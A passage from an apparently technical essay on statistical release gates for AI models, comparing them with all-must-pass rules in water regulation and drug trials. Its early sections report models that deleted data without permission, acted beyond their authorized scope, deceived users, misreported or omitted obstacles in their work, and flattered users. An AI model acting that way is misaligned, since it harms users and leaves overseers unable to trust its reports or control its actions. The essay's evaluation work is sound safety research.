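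Investigators can also look for evidence outside the original test. In long simulated conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's pass rate on emotional reliance, which concerns users' unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. OpenAI reported that the fall was not significant. It also checked online experiments with the model and saw no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to keep monitoring the behavior after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. This is stronger evidence than nonsignificance alone, because online data can show a problem as well as rule one out. But OpenAI did not publish how many conversations it checked, so readers can't tell how large an increase it could have missed.

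The same kind of check can confirm a regression. In simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's use inside the company. It accepted the regression as real, warned users to supervise the model on long tasks, and released the model because the absolute rates were low.

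### A model that OpenAI blocked and one that it withdrew

OpenAI made a different decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which had the same kind of fault. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and communicating its work to the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission or used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

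These accounts include no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't calculate how likely a chance failure was. The model failed on related behaviors and testers had specific examples of its misconduct, which makes a real regression more plausible. There was also a likely mechanism. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was complete, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression.

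Even if these behaviors really do trade off, a model could still meet both floors. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that September and reported that it was both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that the two new models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting their work, as quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This suggests that GPT-6.1's problem with scope was avoidable, while honest reporting remained difficult. OpenAI may also have changed its thresholds between the two decisions, but nobody outside the company can check this without seeing them.

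A real regression can also fail to appear as a low score, as happened with the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so it had no score to test for significance and no flagged answers to review. Reading a sample of ordinary answers that had passed every test might have revealed the flattery. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI searched the simulated ChatGPT answers for kinds of misbehavior that its existing categories didn't cover, and found none.

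## All-must-pass rules in water regulation and drug trials

European water regulators and American drug regulators used all-must-pass rules long before AI developers did. Both have had to decide how many healthy lakes or useful drugs they were willing to fail.

### One out, all out

The European Union's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, requires member states to rate their lakes, rivers and coastal waters as high, good, moderate, poor or bad. Governments must restore any water body rated below good. The deadline was originally 2015 and has been extended to 2027.

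The ecological rating depends on several biological elements, including algae, larger water plants, bottom-dwelling invertebrates and fish. The Directive does not specify how to combine these elements (Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues, 2015, *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes*). In 2005, official guidance recommended the "one out, all out" rule, under which the whole water body gets the rating of its worst element. A lake with four elements in good condition and one in poor condition is therefore rated poor.

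The all-must-pass rule in water regulation is meant as a precaution, since damage to one part of an ecosystem is a sign that something is wrong with the whole. Different organisms respond to different pressures, such as fertilizer runoff or loss of habitat, so healthy fish don't make up for damaged plant life. Developers have a similar reason for making every behavioral floor mandatory, since a model that rarely flatters its users may still help someone make a weapon.

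### False downgrades in simulated lake surveys

Moe and colleagues compared four ways of combining five elements in ten Polish lakes. They used standard deviations of about 0.05 for four elements and 0.10 for invertebrates, on a quality scale from 0 to 1 where each class is about 0.2 wide. They estimated three of these five values from repeated samples and assumed the other two. They then simulated 10,000 new results for each element in each lake, and repeated the simulation with errors two and three times as large.

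The total number of wrong ratings did not differ significantly between the rules, but the worst-element rule produced significantly more false downgrades than averaging, and simple averaging produced more false upgrades. Larger measurement errors led to more wrong ratings under the worst-element rule but had no detectable effect under averaging.

Lake Kiełpińskie, for example, is rated moderate because two of its elements are in moderate condition and the other three are good or high. A survey would have to overestimate both moderate elements to rate the lake good, but underestimate only one of them to rate it poor. Using the study's index values and assuming independent errors, the chance of a downgrade is about 10% and the chance of an upgrade is about 1%. If the errors are twice as large, those chances rise to about 37% and 6%.

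Nobody knows the true condition of the lakes, so the simulations treat each lake's measured rating as correct. They show how often a new survey would give a different rating from the first, not how often the first was wrong. The worst-element rule rated none of the ten lakes good, so none of its simulated downgrades could be from good to moderate, the error that leads to unnecessary restoration.

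Caroni and colleagues (2013), in *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters*, compared the rules on simulated and monitoring data. According to Moe and colleagues, the Swedish lakes in that study had two to four elements each, and larger errors again increased false downgrades more under the worst-element rule than under averaging. Caroni and colleagues found the worst-element rule acceptable when measurement error was not high and the elements reflected different pressures. Adding elements was especially problematic when they all reflected the same pressure. Each new element is then another noisy reading of the same pollution, and the rule uses only the lowest reading.

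### The benefit of the doubt

Ellis (2007), in *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification*, reports that British regulators considered three approaches to these errors, each corresponding to a pass rule for AI models. The "fail-safe" approach, like the non-inferiority rule, requires the measured quality to be somewhat better than the standard. The "benefit-of-doubt" approach, like the no-detected-harm rule, allows it to be somewhat worse. The "face-value" approach, like the point-estimate rule, ignores sampling error.

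The regulators generally gave the benefit of the doubt, and most assessments required 95% confidence before failing a water body. They argued that because the regulator takes the samples, it would be unfair to penalize a company that discharges into a river for sampling error. The approach also avoids spending money to clean up water that already meets the standard.

Each additional element still raises the risk of a false failure. Ellis considers a site that lies on the boundary between good and moderate for every element, with independent errors. At 95% confidence, it fails 5.0% of the time with one element, 9.8% with two, 14.3% with three, 18.5% with four and 22.6% with five. Under the face-value approach, the same site would fail about 97% of the time with five elements.

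One proposed remedy was to require about 99% confidence for each of five elements, which would bring the overall risk back to 5%. Tony Warn, a policy manager at the Environment Agency, objected that people could then add clean elements to weaken the test on a polluted one. A Bonferroni correction has the same effect in a gate that passes when no harm is detected. Ellis saw considerable merit in choosing two or three elements carefully, testing each at 95% confidence, and accepting a 10% to 15% risk for a site on the boundary of all of them, since few real sites would be.

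Giving the benefit of the doubt also leaves some polluted waters untreated. In one of Ellis's examples, a site is rated good despite 70% confidence that it is below good, because failing it requires 95% confidence. With very little monitoring, regulators may be unable to fail a site however bad it is. Some participants wanted to lower the required confidence in such cases. Others thought this unwise because such poor data are a reason to improve the monitoring.

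### Possible errors in Polish chemical ratings

The Directive also requires a chemical rating, which can only be good or below good. The rating covers 45 substances, about as many as the 40 floors in the gate. If any one substance exceeds its limit, the whole water body is rated below good.

Loga and Przeździecki (2021), in *Uncertainty of chemical status in surface waters*, analyzed Polish monitoring data from 2016 to 2018, covering more than 1,200 river water bodies and about 200 or more lakes each year. They estimated the probability that each substance's rating was wrong and used the highest of these probabilities for the whole water body. They considered the rating possibly incorrect if that probability was above 50%, as it was for about 25% of the rivers and 30% of the lakes rated good, and for about 20% of both the rivers and the lakes rated below good. Such errors may leave some polluted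 waters untreated and lead to expensive treatment of some clean ones.

The percentages for waters rated good are probably too high. In one lake, the average concentration of benzo(a)pyrene, a pollutant, was 0.00016 micrograms per liter, just under the limit of 0.00017. Loga and Przeździecki estimate a probability of about 80% that the good rating based on this average was wrong. If errors are equally likely in either direction, the probability should be slightly below 50%. The 80% figure could come from using the spread of single measurements instead of the standard error of their average, and counting impossible negative concentrations as violations.

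Using only the highest probability also creates errors. A good rating is wrong if even one substance truly exceeds its limit. If ten substances each have an independent 10% chance of doing so, the rating has about a 65% chance of being wrong, but this method gives 10%. The method can overstate the risk when a water body is rated below good for several violations, because that rating is wrong only if every recorded violation is false. Loga and Przeździecki left out correlations between substances, partly because including them would have made the method too complicated for water managers.

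Many of the concentrations were too low for laboratories to measure reliably. EU rules replace each such result with half the lowest reliably measurable concentration. A series of these identical values has no spread, so the rating seems certain, just as a model with no violations in 400 prompts seems to have a standard error of zero. Loga and Przeździecki corrected for this by assuming a larger spread. The share of good-rated rivers with an error probability of at most 10% then fell from 28.5% to 11.7%.

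Long lists of requirements can also cause real failures. Loga and Przeździecki cite researchers who suggest that with a longer list of chemicals, no water body in the EU would be rated good. More precise measurement would not improve those ratings if the pollution is present.

### Averaging, exclusion and reported confidence

Averaging reduces false downgrades, but it can hide real damage. The worst-element rule rated none of the ten Polish lakes good, a simple average rated two good, and a weighted average that gave invertebrates less influence rated three good. The weighted average rated Lake Dąbrowa Mała good even though two of its five elements were poor, one was moderate and two were high. The worst-element rule rated the same lake poor, and the simple average rated it moderate. Moe and colleagues warn that people could choose the weights to get the result they want.

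Regulators can also leave out the least certain element, as the 2005 guidance allows. When Moe and colleagues excluded invertebrates, two of the ten lakes moved up a class, though neither reached "good". But the excluded element may be the one that most needs protection, and regulators who routinely ignore it may eventually stop monitoring it.

Ellis describes a way to pool the statistical evidence from several elements instead of averaging their quality. In one example, four elements give 51%, 85%, 92% and 90% confidence that a site is moderate or better, and pooling them gives 97%. In another example, with five lakes, pooling put two of them one class higher than the worst-element rule did. The participants decided against pooling because the elements almost always reflect at least partly different pressures. They also agreed to choose the method before seeing the data. Otherwise, an assessor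 could try the worst-element rule first and switch to pooling if the result was disappointing.

A third option is to keep the rule and report how certain each rating is. Moe and colleagues suggest describing an element near a boundary as, for example, 60% poor and 40% moderate. This shows which ratings could easily change, but regulators still have to decide whether to restore the lake. The reported confidence also has to reflect measurement error. Poland reported low confidence in its chemical ratings for 56% of its water bodies and high confidence for 30%, but it based these labels only on how complete the data were.

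### Co-primary endpoints in drug trials

An endpoint is an outcome that a trial uses to judge a treatment, such as survival or freedom from pain. Endpoints are co-primary if a drug has to succeed on all of them to count as effective. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives migraine as an example in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). A migraine trial can require a drug to increase both the share of patients free of pain after two hours and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. Trials of combination vaccines likewise require the vaccine to work against each disease it targets.

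The FDA does not require a stricter significance level for co-primary endpoints, for the same reason that an intersection-union test needs no correction. The FDA does ask for a correction when success on any one of several endpoints would be enough.

Requiring every endpoint to pass lowers joint power. To keep at least an 80% chance of success on both of two endpoints, the FDA suggests giving each one about 90% power, the same figure that Spotify's power correction gives for two guardrail metrics.

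Some people have suggested making each test easier to pass by raising the significance level from 5% to 6% or 7%. The FDA calls this unacceptable because it weakens the evidence on aspects of the disease that are all critical. With two independent endpoints, each with 80% power at the 5% level, raising the level to 7% would also increase the chance of passing both tests only from 64% to about 70%.

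Enrolling more patients helps more. Suppose 30% of patients on a placebo and 40% of those on the drug improve on each endpoint, and the trial tests each endpoint at the two-sided 5% level. The table shows how many patients the trial needs for at least an 80% chance of succeeding on every endpoint.

| Co-primary endpoints | Chance of overall success with 350 patients per group, if independent | Power needed on each endpoint | Patients needed per group |
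|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | about 350 |
| 2 | 64% | 90% | about 470 |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | about 620 |
| 40 | 0.01% | 99.5% | about 930 |

The FDA advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints, unless the additional ones are clinically very important. Going from one endpoint to two in this example requires about 240 more patients across both groups.

A trial can avoid the problem by combining each patient's outcomes into one. In the migraine trial, a patient would count as a success only if both the pain and the other symptom were gone, and the trial would test that single success rate. The FDA notes that this can be more efficient when the outcomes tend to improve together, but can reduce power when they don't.

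Trials of heart drugs often count the first heart attack, stroke or death as one combined outcome. A good overall result can then hide harm, as averaging can in lakes. The FDA warns that the benefit may come mainly from the least serious event while a more serious one becomes more common, so it expects trials to report each part of a combined outcome as well as the total. In RENAAL, a kidney disease trial, 52% of the first events were doublings of creatinine in the blood and 29% were deaths.

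### What carries over to AI release gates

Adding elements that reflect the same pressure is also a problem when testing AI models. If five floors all test whether a model refuses to help with fraud, and differ only in prompt wording, a developer can combine the prompts into one larger test with a single floor. This reduces both the standard error and the number of chances to fail. Combining a fraud test with a test of needless refusal would let a good score on one hide a bad score on the other. Deciding whether to combine fraud tests across languages is harder, because an overall score could hide dangerous help in one language.

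A tester could also follow the migraine trial's approach by grading each answer for both safety and usefulness and counting it as acceptable only if it meets both standards. But many behaviors need different prompts, so they can't be graded on the same answer. The developer would also have to set a new floor for the combined rate, since a model that meets a 95% floor on each standard could still fail one or the other on almost 10% of its answers.

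Collecting more samples is much harder in water monitoring than in model evaluation. Loga and Przeździecki note that some water measurements happen only once in a six-year planning cycle. Regulators can therefore rarely quadruple the sample to halve the standard error, and they often have to choose between unnecessary restoration and weaker protection. A developer with automatic grading can usually run four times as many prompts, so it has less reason to average its floors or drop the noisy ones.

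A developer can also retrain a model that fails and submit it again, whereas a regulator can't replace a polluted lake with a new version. Resubmission makes a false block easier to recover from, but each new candidate adds another chance of a false release. The rules for combining a lake's elements don't protect against this risk, because they are meant for rating a single lake.

The British argument for giving the benefit of the doubt doesn't apply well to release gates either. A water regulator chooses the sample and others bear the consequences of its errors, whereas a developer chooses the sample for its own release gate and benefits from a release. Drug approval is the closer parallel, because the company that wants to sell the drug has to show that it works, and a trial with too few patients makes that harder.

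## How to tell a chance failure from a real conflict between floors

A model that fails a non-inferiority gate may still meet every floor. On a 95% floor tested with 400 prompts, 388 or more passes certify the model at the 5% level, and 372 or fewer show that it violates the floor. Any score in between is inconclusive. A model with a true pass rate of 96% gets an inconclusive score about 81% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 94% does so about 77% of the time.

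Most failures at this sample size therefore don't show that the model violates the floor, let alone that the floors conflict.

### What "No Solution Found" can mean

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a class of algorithms whose output has the same ambiguity. They named these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines an undesirable behavior and the highest acceptable probability, $\delta$, of getting a model that shows it. The algorithm must then satisfy

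$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm produces from them, and $g$ is positive if that model breaks the user's limit.

In one example, the algorithm uses 20% of the data to choose a candidate and the other 80% to calculate an upper confidence bound on its undesirable behavior. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can keep the existing system. This works like a non-inferiority gate that falls back on the incumbent.

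Too little data can produce this output even when a good solution exists. Thomas and colleagues simulated insulin treatment for a person with type 1 diabetes and required that any new treatment not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. The algorithm needed three to six months of data before it could safely improve on the existing treatment. A user who stopped after a few weeks might have concluded that no safe improvement was possible.

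An impossible request produces the same output. In another of their examples, an algorithm predicts the aptitude of job applicants from two groups whose true average aptitudes are +1 and −1. The user asks for both the average prediction and the average prediction error to be about the same in the two groups. An error is the prediction minus the true value, so the gap between the groups' average errors always equals the gap between their average predictions minus 2. If one gap is near zero, the other is near 2 in size. No predictor can meet both conditions, however much data the user collects.

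*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) identifies both causes and describes a property, consistency, that helps to distinguish them. If a fair model exists, a consistent algorithm's chance of returning one approaches 100% as the data grow. So "No Solution Found" is stronger evidence of a conflict if it persists with much more data, but consistency doesn't establish how much data is enough. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the safety guarantee, so the output means little unless the user knows how often the algorithm finds solutions when they exist.

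Thomas and colleagues reject dropping the safety condition, even for users who keep getting this output. They do mention a weaker condition, which a model meets unless someone can use the available data to show with high confidence that it breaks the limit. This is the no-detected-harm rule, and it is easy to satisfy with a small data set.

### Testing whether every candidate violates a floor

A developer can show that none of its tested candidates meets all the floors, but this takes a different test from the one in the release gate. Suppose there are $J$ candidates and $K$ floors. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that it meets all $K$ floors. The tester rejects this hypothesis if the upper confidence bound on the candidate's worst floor is below that floor, using a level of $\alpha/K$. If the candidate does meet every floor, each floor has at most an $\alpha/K$ chance of producing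 a false rejection, so

$$P(\text{reject a sound candidate}) \le K \cdot \frac{\alpha}{K} = \alpha.$$

The division by $K$ is necessary because the tester picks the worst of $K$ results.

The tester claims that no candidate meets all the floors only after rejecting all $J$ hypotheses. If the claim is false, at least one candidate meets them all, and the tester rejects that one with probability at most $\alpha$. So the tester doesn't also need to divide $\alpha$ by $J$, just as a non-inferiority gate doesn't need to divide it by the number of floors.

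In the 40-floor gate, the test requires a score of 365 or lower out of 400 on at least one floor. A sound candidate with a true rate of 96% on every floor has less than a one in a thousand chance of scoring that low on any of them, but it fails the point-estimate gate more than 99% of the time. Ten failed candidates may therefore provide no evidence of a conflict.

At this sample size, the test also misses most small violations. It detects a violation about 2% of the time when a floor's true rate is 94%, and about 82% of the time when the true rate is 90%. If five candidates each had one floor at 90%, the tester would reject all five only about 37% of the time. If those floors were at 94% instead, the tester would need about 11,500 prompts per floor, or 2.3 million in total, to have an 80% chance of rejecting all five candidates.

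Testing in two stages takes fewer prompts. The tester can use a small first test to find each candidate's most suspicious floor, then test only that floor on fresh prompts. Because the fresh prompts weren't used to choose the floor, the tester can use the full 5% level. If the first test picked the right floors, about 6,000 prompts per candidate, or 30,000 for all five, would then give the same power.

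Neither version supports a conclusion about models the developer hasn't tested. Five checkpoints from one training run may share a weakness that another training method would remove. A claim about all possible models needs an argument that covers them all, like the arithmetic in the aptitude example. Similarly, if one floor required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of requests and another required it to answer at least 95% of the same set, no model could meet both. Real floors on harmful requests and needless refusals use different requests, so arithmetic alone doesn't rule out meeting both.

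### Feasibility determination in simulation research

Researchers who use simulations to compare designs call this kind of problem feasibility determination. The user has a list of alternatives, called systems, and wants to know which meet every constraint. *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company choosing rules for reordering stock. The company might accept at most a 1% chance that yearly costs exceed $1.4 million, and at most a 1% chance of running out of stock during the year.

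A system extremely close to a threshold could take almost unlimited simulation to classify, so the user sets a tolerance. Zhou, Andradóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems*, describe the three resulting classes:

- A desirable system clears every threshold by at least the tolerance.
- An unacceptable system misses at least one threshold by the tolerance or more.
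- An acceptable system is anything in between, and either decision about it counts as correct.

With a tolerance of 1 point in the 40-floor gate, a model is desirable if its true rate is at least 96% on every behavior and unacceptable if its true rate is 94% or below on any of them. A model at 94.5% on one behavior and 97% on the rest counts as acceptable, even though it misses one of the 95% floors. A developer who can't accept such a model has to set the thresholds higher.

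Zhou and colleagues build on a procedure that Batur and Kim published in 2010. It adds observations one at a time and keeps a running total of how far they are above or below the threshold. In its recommended form, it continues as long as the total stays between plus and minus

$$\frac{h^2 S^2}{2\epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon r}{2},$$

where $r$ is the number of observations so far, $S^2$ is their variance as estimated from an initial sample, $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, and $h^2$ is a constant that grows as the permitted error rate shrinks. The two limits start far apart and approach each other in a straight line, so they form a triangle and the test has to end. If the total counts violations, leaving through the bottom means that the system meets the constraint, and leaving through the top means that it doesn't. One violated constraint is enough to rule a system out.

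The procedure divides $\alpha$ by the number of constraints and also accounts for the number of systems, to limit the chance that any of its decisions is wrong. The claim that every tested candidate fails is weaker and needs no correction for the number of candidates.

Sequential testing saves the most prompts when the true rate is far from the floor. For one candidate in the 40-floor gate, with $\alpha$ at 5% and a tolerance of 1 point, the formula implies an average of roughly 1,500 prompts on a floor where the true rate is 96%. A fixed-size test with the same error limits would need about 4,300. Where the true rate is 98%, the sequential test's average falls to around 340.

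Zhou and colleagues reduce the number of observations further by also trying larger tolerances, with thresholds shifted to preserve the original guarantee. In simulations with one system and one constraint, where the system was 25 times the tolerance away from the threshold, their methods needed between 31.7% and 68.7% as many observations as Batur and Kim's. When the system was exactly one tolerance away, they needed 10% to 24% more than Batur and Kim's. The reduction was larger with 99 widely spread systems and four constraints, where the best method needed 2,917 observations in total instead of 15,378.

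These procedures assume normally distributed observations, so applying them directly to pass-or-fail answers could produce serious errors. Zhou and colleagues estimate the variance from an initial sample of 20. A model with a true pass rate of 94% will have no violations in its first 20 answers 29% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, so the triangle shrinks to nothing and the model passes immediately.

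Kim and colleagues avoid this with a procedure that uses the pass-or-fail results directly and needs no variance estimate. They define the tolerance as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of violations per acceptable answer. With a ratio of 1.25, the acceptable zone runs from violation rates of about 4.0% to 6.2% for a ceiling of 5%, and from about 0.08% to 0.125% for a ceiling of 0.1%. A fixed tolerance of 1 percentage point would make no sense for the stricter ceiling, because the zone would extend below zero.

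### Running the incumbent against itself

A developer can measure how many failures noise alone produces by running the incumbent through the gate as if it were a new candidate. Kaplan calls this a null test and compares two independent samples of answers from the same model, so any failure on a relative floor is false.

Suppose the incumbent has a true rate of 96% on all 40 behaviors, each floor allows a drop of 1 point, and each run uses its own 400 prompts per behavior. If the incumbent is compared with itself, it fails each floor about 21% of the time, or about eight floors on average. A new candidate that fails nine floors is therefore not evidently worse. If it fails 14 or more, chance is a poor explanation, since the incumbent would fail that many only about 2.5% of the time.

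The incumbent's two runs should differ from each other in the same ways as the test conditions in the real comparison. If the developer tests the candidate and incumbent on the same prompts, it should also use the same prompts for both runs of the incumbent. Fewer comparisons will then fail than if the prompts differed. Kaplan cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed their answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the same version was asked again. If pass-or-fail marks changed that often, the incumbent would fail about four of the 40 floors against itself at the lower rate and about eight at the higher rate.

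The total number of failed floors can hide a single large failure. In this example, a drop of 6 points on one behavior is more than four standard errors, so it needs investigation even if the candidate fails only eight floors in all. The null test also can't detect consistent grader errors, because they affect both runs equally.

### Retesting failed floors on fresh prompts

A floor that failed by chance will probably pass on a new set of prompts, while a violated floor will probably fail again. In the 40-floor gate, a model at 96% on every behavior fails five floors on average. If the tester retests five such floors with 400 new prompts each, all five will pass about half the time.

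The next table is for a candidate that violates two of the 40 floors. Its true rate is 94% on those two and 96% on the other 38. The table shows the average number of floors the candidate has failed to meet in every test so far.

| Test | Sound floors | Violated floors | Share of failures that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.8 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Second | 0.6 | 1.2 | 66% |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.9 | 92% |

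A floor that fails three times in a row is very likely a real problem. But a single pass on a retest is weak evidence that a floor is met, because by the third test, on average, more than one of the two violated floors has passed at least once.

A larger retest works better than several small ones. With 4,000 fresh prompts, a model at 96% almost always passes, and one at 94% passes only about 0.4% of the time. Retesting five floors at this size takes 20,000 prompts, compared with 160,000 for the whole gate.

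The retest needs prompts that are new in substance. If the tester rewords the old prompts or fills the same templates with new details, an unlucky selection of prompts carries over into the retest. Systematic grader errors also recur, so if the failure repeats, people should review the answers before anyone retrains the model.

### Retesting until a pass

Retesting is misleading when a developer stops at the first pass and counts only that result. A model with a true rate of 94% has a 23% chance of passing a 95% floor on a test of 400 prompts. Its chance of passing at least once rises to about 54% with three attempts and 93% with ten.

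Allowing each floor up to three attempts is tempting because it raises the sound candidate's chance of passing all 40 from 0.43% to 92%. But it also makes releasing a candidate that violates a floor much more likely. If a candidate's true rate is 94% on one floor, which violates it, and 96% on the other 39, its chance of release rises from about 0.1% to 50%.

Pooling the data avoids much of the problem. If the developer combines three sets of 400 prompts and requires 95% overall, a model with a true rate of 94% passes about 8% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% passes about 96% of the time. The developer has to commit to using all 1,200 prompts before seeing any results. If it would stop after passing on the first 400, the 94% model still has at least a 23% chance of passing.

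A developer who wants several attempts can divide the permitted error among them. Under a non-inferiority rule, three separate attempts at the 5% level allow a false pass up to 14% of the time. Testing each at 1.67% brings the total back to 5% and raises the requirement from 388 to 390 passes out of 400. This is valid but uses the prompts less efficiently than a single test on all 1,200. A model at 96% passes at least one of the three attempts about 21% of the time, but would pass the single test about 48% of the time. Sequential procedures such as Batur and Kim's, or the confidence sequences that Balachandran uses, also allow early stopping without inflating the error if the tester fixes the rule beforehand.

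A retest rule can apply to narrow passes as well as failures. For example, the developer could decide in advance that any floor with a score below 97% in the first test gets 4,000 fresh prompts, and that only the second result counts. A model with a true rate of 94% would then pass that floor less than 1% of the time. If a candidate had true rates of 96% on five behaviors and 99% on the other 35, the gate would need about 32,000 prompts on average, a fifth of the number needed to test every floor with 4,000. The candidate would pass all 40 floors more than 99% of the time.

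### Comparing failures across candidates

If failures are due to chance, different candidates should mostly fail different floors. Two candidates with true rates of 96% on all 40 floors will each fail about five of them, but will share only 0.6 failures on average. Among five such candidates, there is about an even chance that at least three fail the same floor, and about a 5% chance that at least four do. So if nearly every candidate fails the same floor, that floor is probably too hard for these models, or its test is flawed.

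Shared prompts can create the same pattern. If the tester draws unusually hard prompts for one behavior and uses them for every candidate, the candidates tend to fail that floor together. If all the candidates waver on the same 8% of possible prompts, as the model in the earlier example does, testing two of them on the same prompts raises the average number of failures they share from 0.6 to about 1.8. To remove this effect, the tester can give each candidate its own prompts or repeat the comparison on a new set.

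In a real trade-off, candidates that do better on one floor do worse on the other. But in a large gate, some pairs of floors will show this pattern by chance. A gate with 40 floors has 780 pairs, and with five equally good candidates and independent errors, about 15 of those pairs would have a correlation below −0.9. A tester who searches the results for a conflict will therefore almost certainly find an apparent one. The tester should name the suspected pair before looking at the results, or confirm it with new prompts and new candidates.

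Even a pair of floors chosen before testing can show a false trade-off if both use the same grader and it changes how it scores hedged answers. Blind human labels on a random sample of answers from both floors' tests show whether the trade-off comes from the models or the grader.

### A hypothetical conflict between refusing too little and too much

Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model, each more cautious than the last, and tests each on 4,000 fresh prompts per floor. One floor requires the model to decline 95% of harmful requests, and the other to answer 95% of harmless ones. The scores are invented for illustration.

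| Version | Harmful requests declined | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92.8% | 97.0% |
| B | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| C | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| D | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| E | 97.1% | 92.5% |

Sampling noise can't explain this pattern. Between versions A and E, one score rises by 4.3 points and the other falls by 4.5, and the standard error of each change is about half a point. The correlation of −0.94 would be much weaker evidence by itself, given how often correlations this strong occur by chance among 780 pairs.

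If the developer chose these two floors before the test, a score of about 94.3% or lower on either one is enough to show that a version violates it. All five versions have a score that low, so the developer can claim, with at most a 5% risk of error, that none of them meets both floors. If the developer had picked the pair after looking through all 40 floors, the limit would be about 94.0%. Both of Version C's scores are above that, so the developer could not make the claim.

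The result still applies only to the five versions, which differ in a single setting. A sixth version, trained on better examples of borderline requests, might score 95.9% and 96.1%. Both scores would be high enough to certify it at the 5% level, so the floors would be jointly feasible. The trade-off among the first five versions would be real, but it would come from how the developer trained them.

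An experiment by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) shows how a change of method can improve results on two goals that seem to compete. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, they applied the Seldonian approach to small language models. They started from Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be as helpful as possible while limiting its average harmfulness. They tightened the limit during training to leave a margin for error, then ran a separate safety test that could return "No Solution Found".

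GPT-4 compared the resulting 3-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 new prompts with those of a model trained by Safe RLHF. It judged the new model more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. Ignoring ties, a sign test gives p-values of about 1% for helpfulness and 6% for harmlessness, so the improvement in harmlessness is less certain. The experiment didn't measure needless refusals, and it can't show that any particular pair of floors is feasible. But a developer who had tested only Safe RLHF models might have mistaken the limits of that method for a conflict between helpfulness and safety.

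Chittepu and colleagues had allowed a 10% chance of an unsafe result. In 30 further runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every candidate passed the safety test and none proved unsafe on a large held-out data set. With no unsafe results in 30 runs, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one is about 9.5%, just within the limit.

If the developer in the hypothetical case found no sixth version, it might have to relax a floor. Kim and colleagues let the user list several thresholds for each constraint, from strictest to loosest, and their guarantee covers every threshold on the original list. They also let the user add looser thresholds after finding no feasible system, but describe those methods as heuristic. With fallback floors of 93%, version C would qualify on both behaviors, even after a correction for choosing among five versions. The developer would then accept up to 7 violations per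 100 requests instead of 5, and would have to decide whether that was better than keeping the incumbent.
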